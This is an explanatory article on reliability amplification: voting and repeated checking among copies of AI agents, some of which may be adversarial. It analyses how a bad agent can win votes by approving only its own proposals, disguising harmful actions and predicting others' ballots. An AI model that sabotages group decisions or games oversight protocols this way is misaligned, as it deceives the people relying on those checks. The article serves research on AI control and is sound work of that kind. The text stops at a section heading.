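# Can AI agents recognise each other's good actions better than chance, and can repetition turn that into reliability?

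## What is the problem, and where does the idea come from?

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that try to do what the people responsible for them want. An AI agent is a program that observes a situation and acts in it, for example by answering a question or changing a file. In October 2016, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later worked at OpenAI, proposed reliability amplification for agents that are already mostly trustworthy. Several copies of an agent suggest actions, discuss them and vote, in the hope that the group fails much less often than a single copy.

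Christiano needed a way to increase reliability because small failure rates add up. Suppose an agent makes a bad decision 1% of the time, and someone builds a more capable system out of ten of its decisions, any one of which can spoil the result. All ten are good with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. CeSIA's *Iterated Amplification*, part of an online textbook from a French AI safety centre, gives the failure rate as 9.6%; Christiano rounded it to 10%. The combined system may be more capable than the single agent, but it is about ten times as likely to fail.

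Combining ten of those combinations gives a system that contains a hundred of the original decisions and fails 63% of the time. After one more round there are a thousand decisions, and the chance that all of them are good is about 4 in 100,000. Starting with a more reliable agent only delays the problem. If the original agent fails once in a million decisions, the system fails 63% of the time after six rounds of tenfold combination and is almost certain to fail after seven.

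### What counts as a failure

A policy is a rule, possibly a random one, that maps what an agent observes to what it does. An aligned agent tries to do what its principals want, where its principals are the people it acts for. Christiano called such an agent "benign" in 2016. An agent that books the wrong train because it misread a date is still aligned. A bad agent acts against its principals, and in this argument it is an adversary that picks whichever action does the most harm.

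Christiano defined "mostly aligned" in terms of probabilities. He treated a process that produces agents as a distribution over policies, and called it ε-close to a benign policy if it lies within total variation distance ε of some distribution containing only benign policies. Total variation distance is the largest difference between an event's probabilities under two distributions. For example, suppose a process produces a careful assistant 70% of the time, a blunt but well-meaning one 29% of the time, and a saboteur 1% of the time. Moving the saboteur's 1% to the careful assistant makes the distribution entirely benign and changes no event's probability by more than one percentage point, so the original process is 0.01-close to a benign one.

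The two distributions share at least 1−ε of their probability, and the shared part contains only benign policies because one of the distributions contains nothing else. The rest, at most ε, could be anything, so the cautious assumption is that it is adversarial. Under that assumption, a drawn agent is an aligned policy with probability 1−ε and an adversary with probability ε. The vote is supposed to reduce the failure probability ε.

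This picture requires a benign policy to be benign on every input, so all of the risk comes from random sampling and none from the question. A system that behaves well except on one strange question in a million has a tiny average failure rate, but it does not fit the model if every copy of it goes wrong on that question. Voting among the copies can't help there. Christiano treated such cases as a separate problem, security amplification, which CeSIA describes as aiming to make the bad inputs exponentially hard to find. That is a reasonable way to divide the work, but it leaves open how often real systems fail because of random sampling and how often because of the question.

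### The plan that needed reliable parts

Combining decisions was central to Christiano's larger plan. He was looking for a way to train AI systems on tasks too hard for people to judge directly, and he proposed capability amplification, which means combining many calls to a weak agent into a slower, more capable one. *Capability amplification* (paulfchristiano, 2019), first posted on 2 October 2016, gives a small example. A person asks a question-answering system whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water, and the system cannot answer. So the person asks it easier questions. The system answers that solubility is measured by how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water, and that a litre dissolves 360 grams of salt or two kilograms of sugar. From these answers, the person concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble.

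A single bad agent could make the final answer wrong. If one of the copies had replied that 3,600 grams of salt dissolve in a litre, the person would have concluded that salt is more soluble, and nothing in the other two replies would have exposed the error.

Each call to the weak agent was to take about a second, while the whole amplified procedure could take up to a day, or 86,400 seconds. If the agent fails once in a million calls, and the procedure makes its calls one after another and needs every one to succeed, a day's work fails about 8% of the time. Running calls in parallel allows many more of them, which raises the chance of failure.

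The plan ran in a loop. It started with a trivial agent, amplified it by combining many calls to it, trained a new and faster agent on the combination's output, and then amplified that agent in turn. If the new agent learns by imitation, it also learns to reproduce the bad decisions, at roughly the rate at which they occur, and the next round of amplification raises that rate again. So every round needs a step that brings the failure probability back down. Christiano thought it plausible, but far from certain, that such a step could lower it as fast as amplification raises it.

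He acknowledged that errors spread less in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from scores. If the overseer who gives the scores fails 1% of the time, the average score for any action moves by only about 0.01, so an agent trained to maximise its average score should still avoid very bad actions. But training never fits the scores perfectly, so some chance of a bad decision remains, and combining decisions can make that chance large again.

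Christiano (2018) later collected his writing on the plan in *Iterated Amplification*, on the AI Alignment Forum. In the same year Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) turned the loop into a published training method in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. The evidence for it was thin at that point, and OpenAI acknowledged in *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* that the experiments covered only simple toy algorithmic problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) that he could find no concrete arrangement in which all of the plan's parts worked at the same time. Christiano had rated capability amplification as less tractable than the other problems he was working on. The idea of a vote among copies does not depend on the plan, because anyone who chains together many decisions by an imperfect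 agent faces the same arithmetic.

### The engineer's answer: compute it three times

Computer engineers had dealt with that arithmetic more than sixty years earlier, because a long calculation on unreliable hardware was likely to go wrong somewhere. In a Web of Stories interview, the physicist Murray Gell-Mann described working on the problem with Keith Brueckner in 1951. They considered components that give the right output with a probability barely above one half, and connected them through layers of majority votes. They were trying to prove that the errors would shrink exponentially as they added units. John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, thanked both men for the stimulus and laid out a general theory. According to Leverentz and Thomas (2018), in *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable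 Organisms*, von Neumann's result is that the probability of error can go to zero with enough redundancy.

The simplest method is triple redundancy, which Lyons and Vanderkulk analysed in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* (1962), published in IBM's research journal. Three identical machines do the same computation, and a voting circuit passes on the answer that at least two of them give. If each machine fails independently with probability ε, the vote fails when exactly two machines fail, with probability 3ε²(1−ε), or when all three do, with probability ε³, for a total of 3ε² − 2ε³. This is close to 3ε² when ε is small. If each machine fails 1% of the time, the vote fails about 0.03% of the time. With nine such machines, in three groups of three and a final vote among the groups, the final vote fails fewer than 3 times in ten million.

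By the same formula, voting makes things worse when each machine is wrong more than half the time. If each one fails 70% of the time, the majority fails 78% of the time. For the same reason, it matters whether the vote is on each part of a job or only on the whole. Lyons and Vanderkulk considered a computer that has to run for as long as its average time to failure, so it has only a 37% chance of finishing the job. Triplicating the whole computer lowers that to 31%, but dividing it into 60 modules, triplicating each one and voting after each raises it to 95%. In Christiano's example of ten decisions, voting on each decision brings the combined failure rate down to about 0.3%, while a single vote among three complete sets of decisions leaves it at 2.6%.

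All of these figures apply only if the voting circuit never fails. When Lyons and Vanderkulk assumed that each module's voting circuitry was 99.9% reliable, the computer's reliability peaked at 98.8%, with about a thousand modules. Dividing the computer further lowered its reliability, because every extra module added voters that could fail. Their voters were simple devices, much more reliable than the computer they protected, whereas in Christiano's scheme the agents themselves are the voters.

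### Why agents are harder than circuits

Two working circuits given the same input produce the same bit, so a voter only has to compare their outputs. Two aligned agents asked to plan a project or fix a program may return different proposals that are both good. Comparing the proposals shows only that they differ, so somebody has to judge which ones are acceptable. The argument also has to allow for a bad agent that submits a harmful action disguised as a good one, speaks up for it and then votes, whereas a broken relay doesn't choose when to fail or hide its failure. Agents also have to spend part of their time reading and criticising one another's proposals, which leaves less time for thinking of a good action, while a circuit works just as well with two others running alongside it.

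Debate is one way to organise the criticism. AI agents argue about a claim before a judge who is weaker than they are. Researchers at OpenAI proposed it in 2018 as a route to alignment. The hope is that a judge who could not work out the answer alone can still see which side's argument is sound, because each side has an incentive to point out flaws in the other's. If so, debate could supply the better-than-chance recognition that a vote among agents requires.

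Christiano's procedure draws three agents, lets them talk and make proposals, and has them vote. The important case is when two of the three are aligned and one is bad. If the aligned agents choose blindly in that case, the procedure gains nothing over a single agent. Christiano hoped that they could do better than chance, either at recognising each other or at recognising good actions. He claimed that any non-negligible advantage would give a non-negligible reduction in failures, which repetition could turn into a large one. If g is that advantage, an aligned agent prefers the good proposal to the bad one with probability ½ + g. The claim resembles what Brueckner and Gell-Mann were aiming for, but their components were barely better than a coin at doing the work, whereas Christiano's agents do the work well almost every time and may be only slightly better than a coin at judging one another's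 work.

Turning a small advantage g into a reliable system requires several conditions to hold at once. The advantage must persist from one repetition to the next, even when a bad agent is trying to remove it. Errors must be independent enough for more votes to add information, because copies of one agent that share a blind spot will all vote the same wrong way. Aligned agents must be able to settle on one of many good answers. The bad agent cannot be much more capable than the others, or it will win arguments that it ought to lose. Where a judge decides, its mistakes must not all lean the same way, because repetition does not average out a consistent bias. In a task with many steps, correction must also be strong enough, and use few enough resources, to remove errors faster than new steps add them.

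## How does a vote among three agents turn a small advantage into fewer failures?

In Christiano's protocol for a single decision, three agents, each bad with probability ε, talk and then make one proposal each. They vote by approving as many of the three proposals as they like, and the proposal with the most approvals wins, with ties broken at random. The code for Christiano's larger plan runs this vote just before the step that combines decisions. He gave only orders of magnitude for the vote's effect, so the calculations below are this reference's own unless a source is named.

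The vote's effect depends on how many of the three agents are bad. If ε is 1%, all three are aligned about 97.03% of the time, and the vote hardly matters because none of the proposals is an attack. Two or three are bad about 0.03% of the time. The protocol then fails, because two bad agents can approve each other's proposals and outvote the third. Christiano accepted this risk because its probability falls with the square of ε. The vote therefore matters mainly in the remaining 2.94% of groups, which contain exactly one bad agent.

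If the group picks a proposal at random instead of voting, it chooses a bad one a third of the time when one agent is bad, two thirds of the time when two are, and always when all three are. If each agent is independently bad with probability ε, the group's overall failure rate is ε(1−ε)² + 2ε²(1−ε) + ε³ = ε. This is the same as a single agent's failure rate, because picking a random proposal is the same as picking a random agent. To improve on this, the vote has to choose the bad proposal less than a third of the time when one agent in the group is bad.

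With ε at 1%, all three agents are bad once in a million draws, so the group nearly always has a good proposal to choose. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) separates two kinds of error in systems that propose several actions and then select one. A coverage error means that no proposal was good, and an identification error means that the selector missed a good proposal. More proposals reduce coverage errors but don't help a selector that can't tell good from bad. Christiano's agents start with almost no coverage errors, so nearly all of the remaining risk comes from identification errors.

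### Why approval voting needs a large advantage

Suppose a group has one bad agent and its two aligned agents always approve their own and each other's proposals. Each aligned agent also independently approves the bad agent's proposal with probability q. The bad agent approves only its own proposal, since any other approval would help a rival.

Both good proposals then end up with exactly two approvals. The bad proposal starts with one, from its author. If both aligned agents approve it as well, which happens with probability q², it has three and wins. If exactly one of them does, which happens with probability 2q(1−q), all three proposals tie and the draw picks the bad one a third of the time. If neither does, it loses. So the bad proposal wins with probability

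q² + (2/3)q(1−q).

This is less than one third only if q is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41. If the aligned agents always made the same mistakes, q would have to be below one third. For a starting failure probability of 1%, the results are as follows.

| Chance q that an aligned agent approves the bad proposal | Chance that the bad proposal wins against two good ones | Failure probability after the vote |
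|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 7% | 0.24% |
| 25% | 18.75% | 0.58% |
| 50% | 41.7% | 1.25% |
| 99% | 98.7% | 2.93% |

An agent that approves every good proposal and 99% of the bad ones can tell them apart slightly better than chance. Under this rule, three such agents fail almost three times as often as one. The bad agent benefits because the others vote honestly, approving whatever looks acceptable, while it approves only its own proposals. So Christiano's claim that any non-negligible advantage is enough doesn't hold for the voting rule he chose, at least with three voters and a bad agent that votes tactically.

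The result is worse if aligned agents also misjudge good proposals. If each aligned agent judges the other agents' proposals with the same accuracy, whether those proposals are good or bad, that accuracy must exceed about 67% for the vote to beat a random pick.

Language models tend to approve too much. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, ran discussions among three copies of a Llama 3 model, each with a different expert persona, and changed only the rule for reaching a decision. With approval voting, 59% of discussions ended without an agreed answer, because the agents didn't have to choose and often tied by voting for every answer. On a test of general knowledge, about 27% of the approval votes produced a decision at the first attempt and another 14% did after one more round. The rest were still tied after five rounds, the experimenters' limit. Christiano's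 version would always produce an answer because it breaks ties by lot, but a saboteur among agents this agreeable would win almost every time.

The same experiments also produced a more encouraging result. When Kaesberg and colleagues slipped in deliberately wrong answers written by another small model, the agents challenged 75% of them. If that meant q = 25%, the vote would cut a failure rate of 1% to about 0.6%. But that model was weak, and nobody had disguised its wrong answers. The experimenters also found that answers that looked correct but contained a few false statements could easily get past the vote.

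*When Does Approval Voting Make the "Right Choices"?* (Brams and Kilgour, 2011) proves that, under a mild condition, the proposals most likely to be good get the most approvals on average. The condition is that the average chance of a voter judging a good proposal correctly, plus the average chance of a voter judging a bad one correctly, exceeds 1. Voters who approve every good proposal and 99% of bad ones meet it, with a sum of 1.01. A saboteur makes the condition harder to meet because it approves bad proposals and rejects good ones. Suppose one of three voters is a saboteur and the other two approve every good proposal. The sum then exceeds 1 only if q, the chance that each of those two approves a bad proposal, is below one half.

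Even that is not enough, because their theorem concerns expected votes and a group of three votes only once. At q = 45% the bad proposal gets 1.9 approvals on average against 2 for each good one, yet it wins 37% of the time. If 1% of a very large number of voters were saboteurs and the others judged independently, good proposals would get more approvals for any q below about 99%. The weakness comes from using approval voting in a group so small that one saboteur has a third of the votes.

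### One ballot each

Under a different rule, any advantage helps. Each agent votes for one of the other two agents' proposals. The group then draws one of the three votes at random and carries out the proposal it names.

If one of the three agents is bad, each aligned agent chooses between a good proposal and a bad one. It picks the good one with probability ½ + g, where g is its advantage over chance. The bad agent can't vote for itself, so it has to vote for a good proposal. The lottery picks an aligned agent's ballot two thirds of the time, and that ballot is for the bad proposal with probability ½ − g, so the bad proposal wins with probability (2/3)(½ − g). With no advantage this is one third, the same as a random pick, and any advantage lowers it. If aligned agents pick the good proposal 51% of the time, it falls to 32.7%.

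*Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection* (2023) calls a rule for selecting one member of a group impartial if nobody's own nomination affects whether they are selected. The paper's example is ostracism in classical Athens, where citizens voted on whom to expel. A citizen who feared expulsion had a reason to vote for someone else who was likely to get many votes. Choosing whoever has the most votes isn't impartial, because a person tied for the lead can change the result by moving their own vote. The lottery works because it is impartial, so a bad agent's ballot doesn't affect whether its own proposal wins.

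But the lottery ignores two of the three ballots. Choosing the proposal with the most votes does better if the ballots are secret. When only one aligned agent has voted for the bad proposal, the bad agent can force a three-way tie by voting for the proposal that has no votes. With secret ballots it has to guess which one that is, and it guesses right half the time. Over all cases, the bad proposal wins with probability (1/3)(1−g)(1−2g), compared with (1/3)(1−2g) under the lottery.

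If the bad agent can see or predict the other ballots, it gets its tie every time. The formula then becomes the one for approval voting, with ½ − g in place of q, and the vote helps only if g is above about 0.086. Christiano's agents talk before they vote, which gives a bad agent a good chance to work out how the others will vote. Using the lottery sacrifices some reliability when ballots are secret, but its guarantee holds even if the bad agent knows everything.

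Other rules don't ask anyone for a judgement. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes an algorithm for combining several models, an unknown minority of which may be malicious. The algorithm draws a candidate output from a randomly chosen model and computes the probability that each model assigns to it. It accepts the candidate with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all of them, where s is the number of models that the user assumes to be safe. After R rejected candidates it gives no answer. The risk of an unsafe output is then at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, and nobody has to know which models those are.

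For example, suppose two safe models behave identically and a third produces only answers that they never would. Both safe models give any candidate from the third a probability of zero, so the two lowest probabilities are zero and the algorithm never accepts it. It accepts a candidate from a safe model three quarters of the time. Each round therefore yields a safe answer half the time, and the algorithm gives up after five rounds in about 3% of cases.

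The algorithm works only if the safe models often give the same answers. If they rarely do, it almost always abstains. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even benign language models may overlap very little. The algorithm also doesn't help with copies of a single model that goes wrong by chance. The copies all assign the same probability to a bad output, so the algorithm accepts its first candidate and fails as often as one copy would. In that case, someone still has to judge the proposals.

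### Groups of groups

If the advantage is small, one round of voting reduces the failure probability only a little. Christiano proposed repeating the process, and the simplest way is to treat each group of three as a single agent. Three groups each produce a proposal, the groups vote on the proposals, and the result is the output of a group of nine. Three groups of nine then form a group of 27 in the same way, and so on.

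Suppose that the groups at one level return a bad proposal with probability ε. At the next level, exactly one of three groups does so with probability 3ε(1−ε)², and under the lottery rule the bad proposal then wins with probability (2/3)(½−g). These multiply to (1−2g)ε(1−ε)². If two or three groups return bad proposals, assume that the result is always bad. The failure probability at the next level is then

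ε′ = (1−2g)ε(1−ε)² + 3ε²(1−ε) + ε³.

Subtracting this from the result of a random pick shows when it is an improvement:

ε − ε′ = ε(1−ε)[2g(1−ε) − ε].

The first term in the square brackets is the gain from the advantage in groups with one bad member. The second is the loss in groups with two bad members, where picking a proposal at random would still have chosen the good one a third of the time. The failure probability shrinks exactly when ε/(1−ε) is below 2g. If an agent fails 1% of the time, the advantage only needs to be about 0.005, so it is enough for aligned agents to prefer the good proposal 50.6% of the time. If they prefer it 57.5% of the time, any starting failure probability below 13% will shrink and keep shrinking towards zero.

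Von Neumann also showed, according to *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025), that a noisy circuit can imitate a noiseless one as long as each component's error probability stays below a critical value. His voting gates were themselves noisy, so every layer of votes added new errors. In a group of aligned agents, a careless vote does harm only when one of the proposals is bad, so even a tiny advantage can help if bad proposals are rare enough.

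But each level triples the number of agents. The table shows how many agents it takes to bring a failure probability of 1% below 0.1%.

| Advantage g | Starting failure probabilities that shrink | Levels needed | Agents needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 50% | 1 | 3 |
| 0.25 | below 33% | 4 | 81 |
| 0.15 | below 23% | 7 | 2,187 |
| 0.075 | below 13% | 15 | 14,348,907 |
| 0.02 | below 3.8% | 64 | about 3 × 10³⁰ |

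With g = 0.5, aligned agents always recognise the bad proposal, and the formula reduces to that of triple redundancy, so the failure probability is 0.03% with three agents and below 3 in ten million with nine. With g = 0.075, the first level lowers the failure probability only from 1% to 0.86%. It is still 0.47% after five levels and 0.21% after ten, and it reaches 0.096% after fifteen, which takes more than 14 million agents for one decision. Counting the secret ballots instead of drawing one at random would take ten levels and 59,049 agents.

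For small g, each level multiplies the failure probability by about 1 − 2g, so the number of levels needed grows in proportion to 1/g. Halving the advantage doubles the number of levels and therefore roughly squares the number of agents. An advantage of 0.02, though real, would require more agents than anyone could run.

Christiano expected something close to this pattern. In his best case, two aligned agents can always reach the right consensus, and the failure probability falls from ε to something proportional to ε². He thought a reduction by a constant factor was more likely in general, and hoped the constant would be very good. Here the constant is 1 − 2g. Even with a very large advantage, g = 0.49, the squared term dominates only until the failure probability falls to about 0.7%. Below that, each further level divides it by at most about fifty.

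The constant matters because voting has to undo the increase in failures from combining decisions. Going from 1% to 0.1% offsets one combination of ten. The time agents spend voting also reduces their capability somewhat. Voting divides the failure probability by R and reduces capability by Δ, while combining decisions multiplies the failure probability by R′ and increases capability by Δ′. Under Christiano's condition, the plan makes progress if Δ′/log R′ is greater than Δ/log R. With tenfold combinations and g = 0.25, the gain from one combination must be more than 3.3 times the loss from one round of voting. With g = 0.075, it must be more than 14 times the loss. Christiano called the condition quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing, and its plausibility evidently depends on g.

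### What the repetition takes for granted

The formula uses the same g at every level, which is a strong assumption because the bad proposals that survive each vote tend to be the hardest to spot. Suppose that aligned agents always reject the 15% of bad proposals that are crude, but can only guess about the other 85%, which are polished. The average advantage is 0.075, the same as in the fourth row of the table. The first level removes nearly all of the crude proposals and lowers the failure probability from 1% to about 0.86%. Nearly every bad proposal that reaches the second level is polished, so the advantage there is close to zero, and the remaining fourteen levels slightly raise the failure probability.

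An adversary would submit only polished proposals, so g has to be the advantage that aligned agents keep against the most convincing bad proposal it can produce. Averaging over the bad proposals that happen to turn up will overestimate g.

*The Strength of Weak Learnability* (Schapire, 1990) showed that repeated majority votes among three prediction rules can turn a learning method only slightly better than guessing into one that is almost always right. Michael Kearns had argued that running a weak method many times and taking a majority vote would not be enough. Schapire instead trained the three rules on different examples. The first rule learns from ordinary examples, the second from a mixture on which the first is right only half the time, and the third from examples on which the first two disagree. If each rule has an error of at most α on its own examples, their majority vote has an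 error of at most 3α² − 2α³. Repeating the construction makes the error as small as one likes.

By that formula, rules that are right 51% of the time need 12 levels to get the error below 0.1%. Agents with g = 0.075 need 15 levels just to get from 1% to 0.1%. Schapire's rules improve much faster because each new one specialises in the mistakes of the earlier ones. The method can find those mistakes because every training example comes with the right answer, whereas a group of agents isn't given the right answers to its own proposals. Schapire also had to assume that the weak method keeps its small edge on every distribution of examples, including the hard ones that the construction picks out. That assumption plays the same role as a constant g.

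The formula also assumes that the draws are independent, so that one bad agent in a group doesn't change the chance that the others are bad. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that agents built on language models often share training data and fail in correlated ways, and that when agents read one another's output, a single invented fact can become a premise for all of them. It adds that extending the classical results on majority votes to debates and hierarchies of agents will take new theory. Shared mistakes do the most damage here because they can raise the chance of two bad agents in one group from 0.03% to much closer to 1%.

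The aligned agents' judgements can depend on what happened earlier, however. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, the bound for a task with many steps does not require the steps to be independent, as long as the chance of failure is bounded at every state the system reaches, given everything that led up to it. The formula for groups of groups similarly requires an aligned voter to prefer the good proposal with probability at least ½ + g, whatever the earlier rounds produced.

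Finally, the formula assumes that a group can cast a vote. A group that has returned a good proposal may still contain a bad agent that argues about how the group should vote. With ε at 1% and g at 0.075, about 2% of such groups contain a bad agent at the first level. One solution is to let a randomly chosen member vote for the group. That member is bad at most 1% of the time, so in the worst case the advantage falls from 0.075 to about 0.069. This adds two levels, for a total of 17 levels and about 129 million agents.

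But if single agents can vote, it isn't clear why anyone should build 17 levels of groups, when it would be simpler to have many agents vote directly on a few proposals. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives a bound for a flat vote like this, in a setting where a language model has to produce the one correct next step and every wrong step is less likely than the correct one by some margin. The number of samples needed for each step grows with the inverse square of the margin, but only with the logarithm of the desired reliability. So halving the margin takes about four times as many samples. That margin isn't the same quantity as g, and Christiano's agents don't have a single correct answer to converge on. Still, a fourfold increase is much more manageable than squaring 14 million.

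## How many repeated checks does one decision need?

Voting on a single proposal avoids the tournament of nested groups. One agent proposes an action, and other copies accept or reject it. If the verdicts are favourable enough, the group carries out the action. Otherwise it discards the action and draws another. The number of agents needed depends on how informative each verdict is about the proposal.

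### One check multiplies the odds

A checker is an agent or program that accepts or rejects a proposed action. It accepts a good proposal with probability *a* and a bad one with probability *f*, its false-acceptance rate. The likelihood ratio Λ is *a*/*f*. A checker that accepts 60% of good proposals and 40% of bad ones has Λ = 1.5, so it is barely useful on its own.

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 proposals are good and 100 are bad, so the odds of a good one are 9 to 1. This checker accepts 540 of the good proposals and 40 of the bad ones, and among those it accepts the odds are 13.5 to 1. They have grown by a factor of 1.5. Bayes' rule gives the general statement:

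odds after an acceptance = Λ × odds before it.

A second check on the 580 survivors leaves 324 good and 16 bad, or odds of about 20 to 1. After k acceptances in a row, the odds have been multiplied by Λᵏ, as long as the checks are independent given whether the proposal is good. This requires that the 40 bad proposals that passed the first check be no more likely than other bad proposals to pass the second. If checkers share their mistakes, the condition fails, and repeated checks cannot reduce the error rate below some floor. Aksu (2026) proves the rule in this form in *Odds Law*, and *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* reaches the same result by counting failures.

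A rejection also changes the odds, by (1−*a*)/(1−*f*). For this checker that is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, so one rejection exactly cancels one acceptance.

In the nested vote's terms, an agent like this has an advantage *g* of 0.1. If it judges a good and a bad proposal separately, and tosses a coin when it gives both the same verdict, it picks the good one 60% of the time. In general, *g* is (*a*−*f*)/2.

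### Requiring every check to accept

Suppose we want 99.9% of accepted proposals to be good, which means odds of 999 to 1. If the odds start at 9 to 1, the checks have to multiply them by 111. Eleven acceptances multiply them by about 86 and twelve by about 130, so a proposal needs twelve acceptances in a row.

A good proposal passes twelve such checks with probability 0.6¹², about 0.2%, so the group draws 510 proposals on average before one passes. That takes 6,120 checks per decision if the group runs all twelve on every proposal, or about 1,230 if it stops checking a proposal at the first rejection.

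The number of proposals needed also grows quickly with the target. For 99.99%, the group needs eighteen acceptances in a row and draws nearly 11,000 proposals. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, prove the general result that if a task has N steps and the error allowed at each step shrinks in proportion to 1/N, the chance that a proposal passes unanimously falls as a power of N. The exponent is −ln *a* / ln Λ, which is about 1.26 for this checker, so a task ten times as long needs about 18 times as many proposals at each step. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* contains the same exponent.

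Requiring every check to approve loses few good proposals when the checker almost never rejects good work. A program that verifies formal proofs accepts every valid proof, so running it repeatedly loses none. The same rule loses many good proposals if the checker rejects them 40% of the time.

### Keeping count of the evidence

Twelve acceptances and no rejections multiply the odds by 1.5¹². So do 40 acceptances and 28 rejections, because each rejection cancels one acceptance. A group that requires unanimity discards a proposal at the first rejection, although if the proposal is good, later acceptances would usually outweigh it.

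The alternative is to keep checking the same proposal until acceptances outnumber rejections by twelve. This is a sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The tester multiplies together the likelihood ratios of the verdicts as they come in, and stops when the product crosses an upper or a lower limit. *AgentAssay* (2026) uses it to test whether a change to an AI agent has made it less reliable, and *ConSol* (2025) uses it to decide when a language model's most frequent answer is far enough ahead of the runner-up to stop sampling. (A related rule for long tasks stops when one answer is ahead by k votes.)

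For a good proposal, each check raises the lead by one with probability 0.6 and lowers it by one with probability 0.4, so the lead grows by 0.2 per check on average. Multiplying the odds by 111 takes a lead of 11.6, which at that rate needs about 58 checks. Aksu's formula for the average evidence in a verdict also gives 58. Since the lead is a whole number, the group has to wait for a lead of twelve, which takes about 60 checks on average.

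A bad proposal tends to collect more rejections than acceptances, so without a lower limit the group might check it forever. If the group drops any proposal once rejections outnumber acceptances by five, it accepts 87% of good proposals and 0.67% of bad ones. The ratio of those rates is 1.5¹², so the accepted proposals meet the target, as they would with any lower limit.

| Rule | Good proposals kept | Proposals drawn per acceptance | Checks per acceptance |
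|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve checks accept, stopping at the first rejection | 0.2% | 510 | 1,230 |
| Majority of about 140 checks | 99% | 1.1 | about 155 |
| Lead of twelve, dropping a proposal that falls five behind | 87% | 1.3 | 59 |

The sequential test uses 58 checks on one good proposal, compared with twelve under unanimity, but a proposal almost always fails the unanimity rule before its twelfth check. Raising the target from 99.9% to 99.99% increases the sequential test's required lead from twelve to eighteen and adds about 30 checks, whereas unanimity needs another 10,000 proposals.

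According to *AgentAssay*, Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that this test needs the fewest checks on average of any test with the same error rates, whether the proposal is good or bad. The majority vote in the table needs more checks on average because it fixes the number in advance, so it uses as many on an obvious case as on a close one.

Repeated checks need far fewer agents than nested votes. With the same 10% starting failure rate and *g* = 0.1, groups of groups under the lottery rule need 27 levels, or more than seven trillion agents, to get the failure rate below 0.1%.

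That comparison is too favourable to the checkers, because it assumes that all of them are honest. If 10% of agents are bad, then 10% of the checkers are too, and a bad checker rejects good proposals and accepts bad ones. The acceptance rates become 54% for good proposals and 46% for bad ones, and the average for a good proposal rises from 60 checks to about 375. If more than one sixth of agents were bad, checkers would accept bad proposals more often than good ones. The condition for progress is that ε/(1−ε) is below 2*g*, as it was for groups of groups. Repeating checks on one proposal doesn't tolerate a larger share of bad agents than the tournament does, but it uses far fewer agents.

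### Majority votes and the threshold at one half

People usually reach for a majority vote because it needs no estimate of *a* or *f*. If n voters are each independently right with probability p, and p is above one half, the probability that the majority is wrong is at most

exp(−2n(p−½)²).

Aksu derives this from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. As in the flat vote described earlier, small margins require many more votes. The bound guarantees an error below 0.1% with about 345 voters who are right 60% of the time, or about 34,500 who are right 51% of the time. It overestimates the number needed, giving 237 checks per proposal in the example above, where an exact calculation gives about 140.

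The threshold at one half goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, whose jury theorem of 1785 concerned courts and assemblies. If each juror is independently right more than half the time, the jury's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the jury grows. Adding jurors who are each right less than half the time makes the jury more likely to be wrong.

Computer scientists use the same arithmetic to make randomised algorithms more reliable. These algorithms make random choices and sometimes give wrong answers. If an algorithm for a yes-or-no question is right at least two thirds of the time on every input, taking the majority answer from N runs reduces the probability of error to at most exp(−N/18), so 125 runs are enough to bring it below 0.1%. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) proves the corresponding statement for a checker that runs repeatedly on one fixed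 candidate.

Lu's theorem requires that the checker accept each candidate either at least two thirds of the time or at most one third of the time. It also needs a separate assumption that the candidates the checker usually accepts are the right ones. A checker that is right two thirds of the time on average may still accept a particular bad proposal nine times out of ten, and a majority vote over repeated checks will then accept that proposal almost every time.

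For checks of a single proposal, the majority rule works if *a* is above one half and *f* is below it. This is a stronger requirement than Λ > 1. Consider a lenient checker that accepts 95% of good proposals and 60% of bad ones. Its Λ is about 1.6, slightly better than the checker in the example, yet a majority of 25 such checks accepts 85% of bad proposals, and with more checks it would accept nearly all of them. The checks can still separate good proposals from bad ones, because a rejection is eight times as likely for a bad proposal as for a good one. Raising the threshold from 13 acceptances out of 25 to 20 lets through 99.9% of good proposals and only 3% of bad ones. The sequential test would use the same information without anyone having to choose this threshold, but it needs reasonably accurate estimates of *a* and *f*, which have to come from proposals whose quality is already known.

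Language models that judge other models' answers can be lenient in this way. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) used published verdicts from eight such judges on answers to the 500 competition mathematics problems in MATH-500. A randomly chosen judge accepted 93.1% of right answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. Taking the majority of nine calls raised these figures to 95.5% and 53.4%, so Λ fell slightly, from 1.84 to 1.79. The share of problems solved after checking barely changed.

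The same procedure helped on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of right ones by 7%. With 64 candidate answers to choose from, the system solved 4.8 percentage points more questions using nine calls than using one. Iyengar's exact condition explains both results. If there are plenty of candidates, a majority vote raises the share of accepted answers that are right only when it multiplies the acceptance rate of right answers by a larger factor than that of wrong answers.

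Both gains are much smaller than independent checks would give. Nine independent, unanimous verdicts from the MATH-500 judges would multiply the odds by more than 200. But a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, about twice as many as expected if the judges made mistakes independently at the same rates.

### Checking again or drawing again

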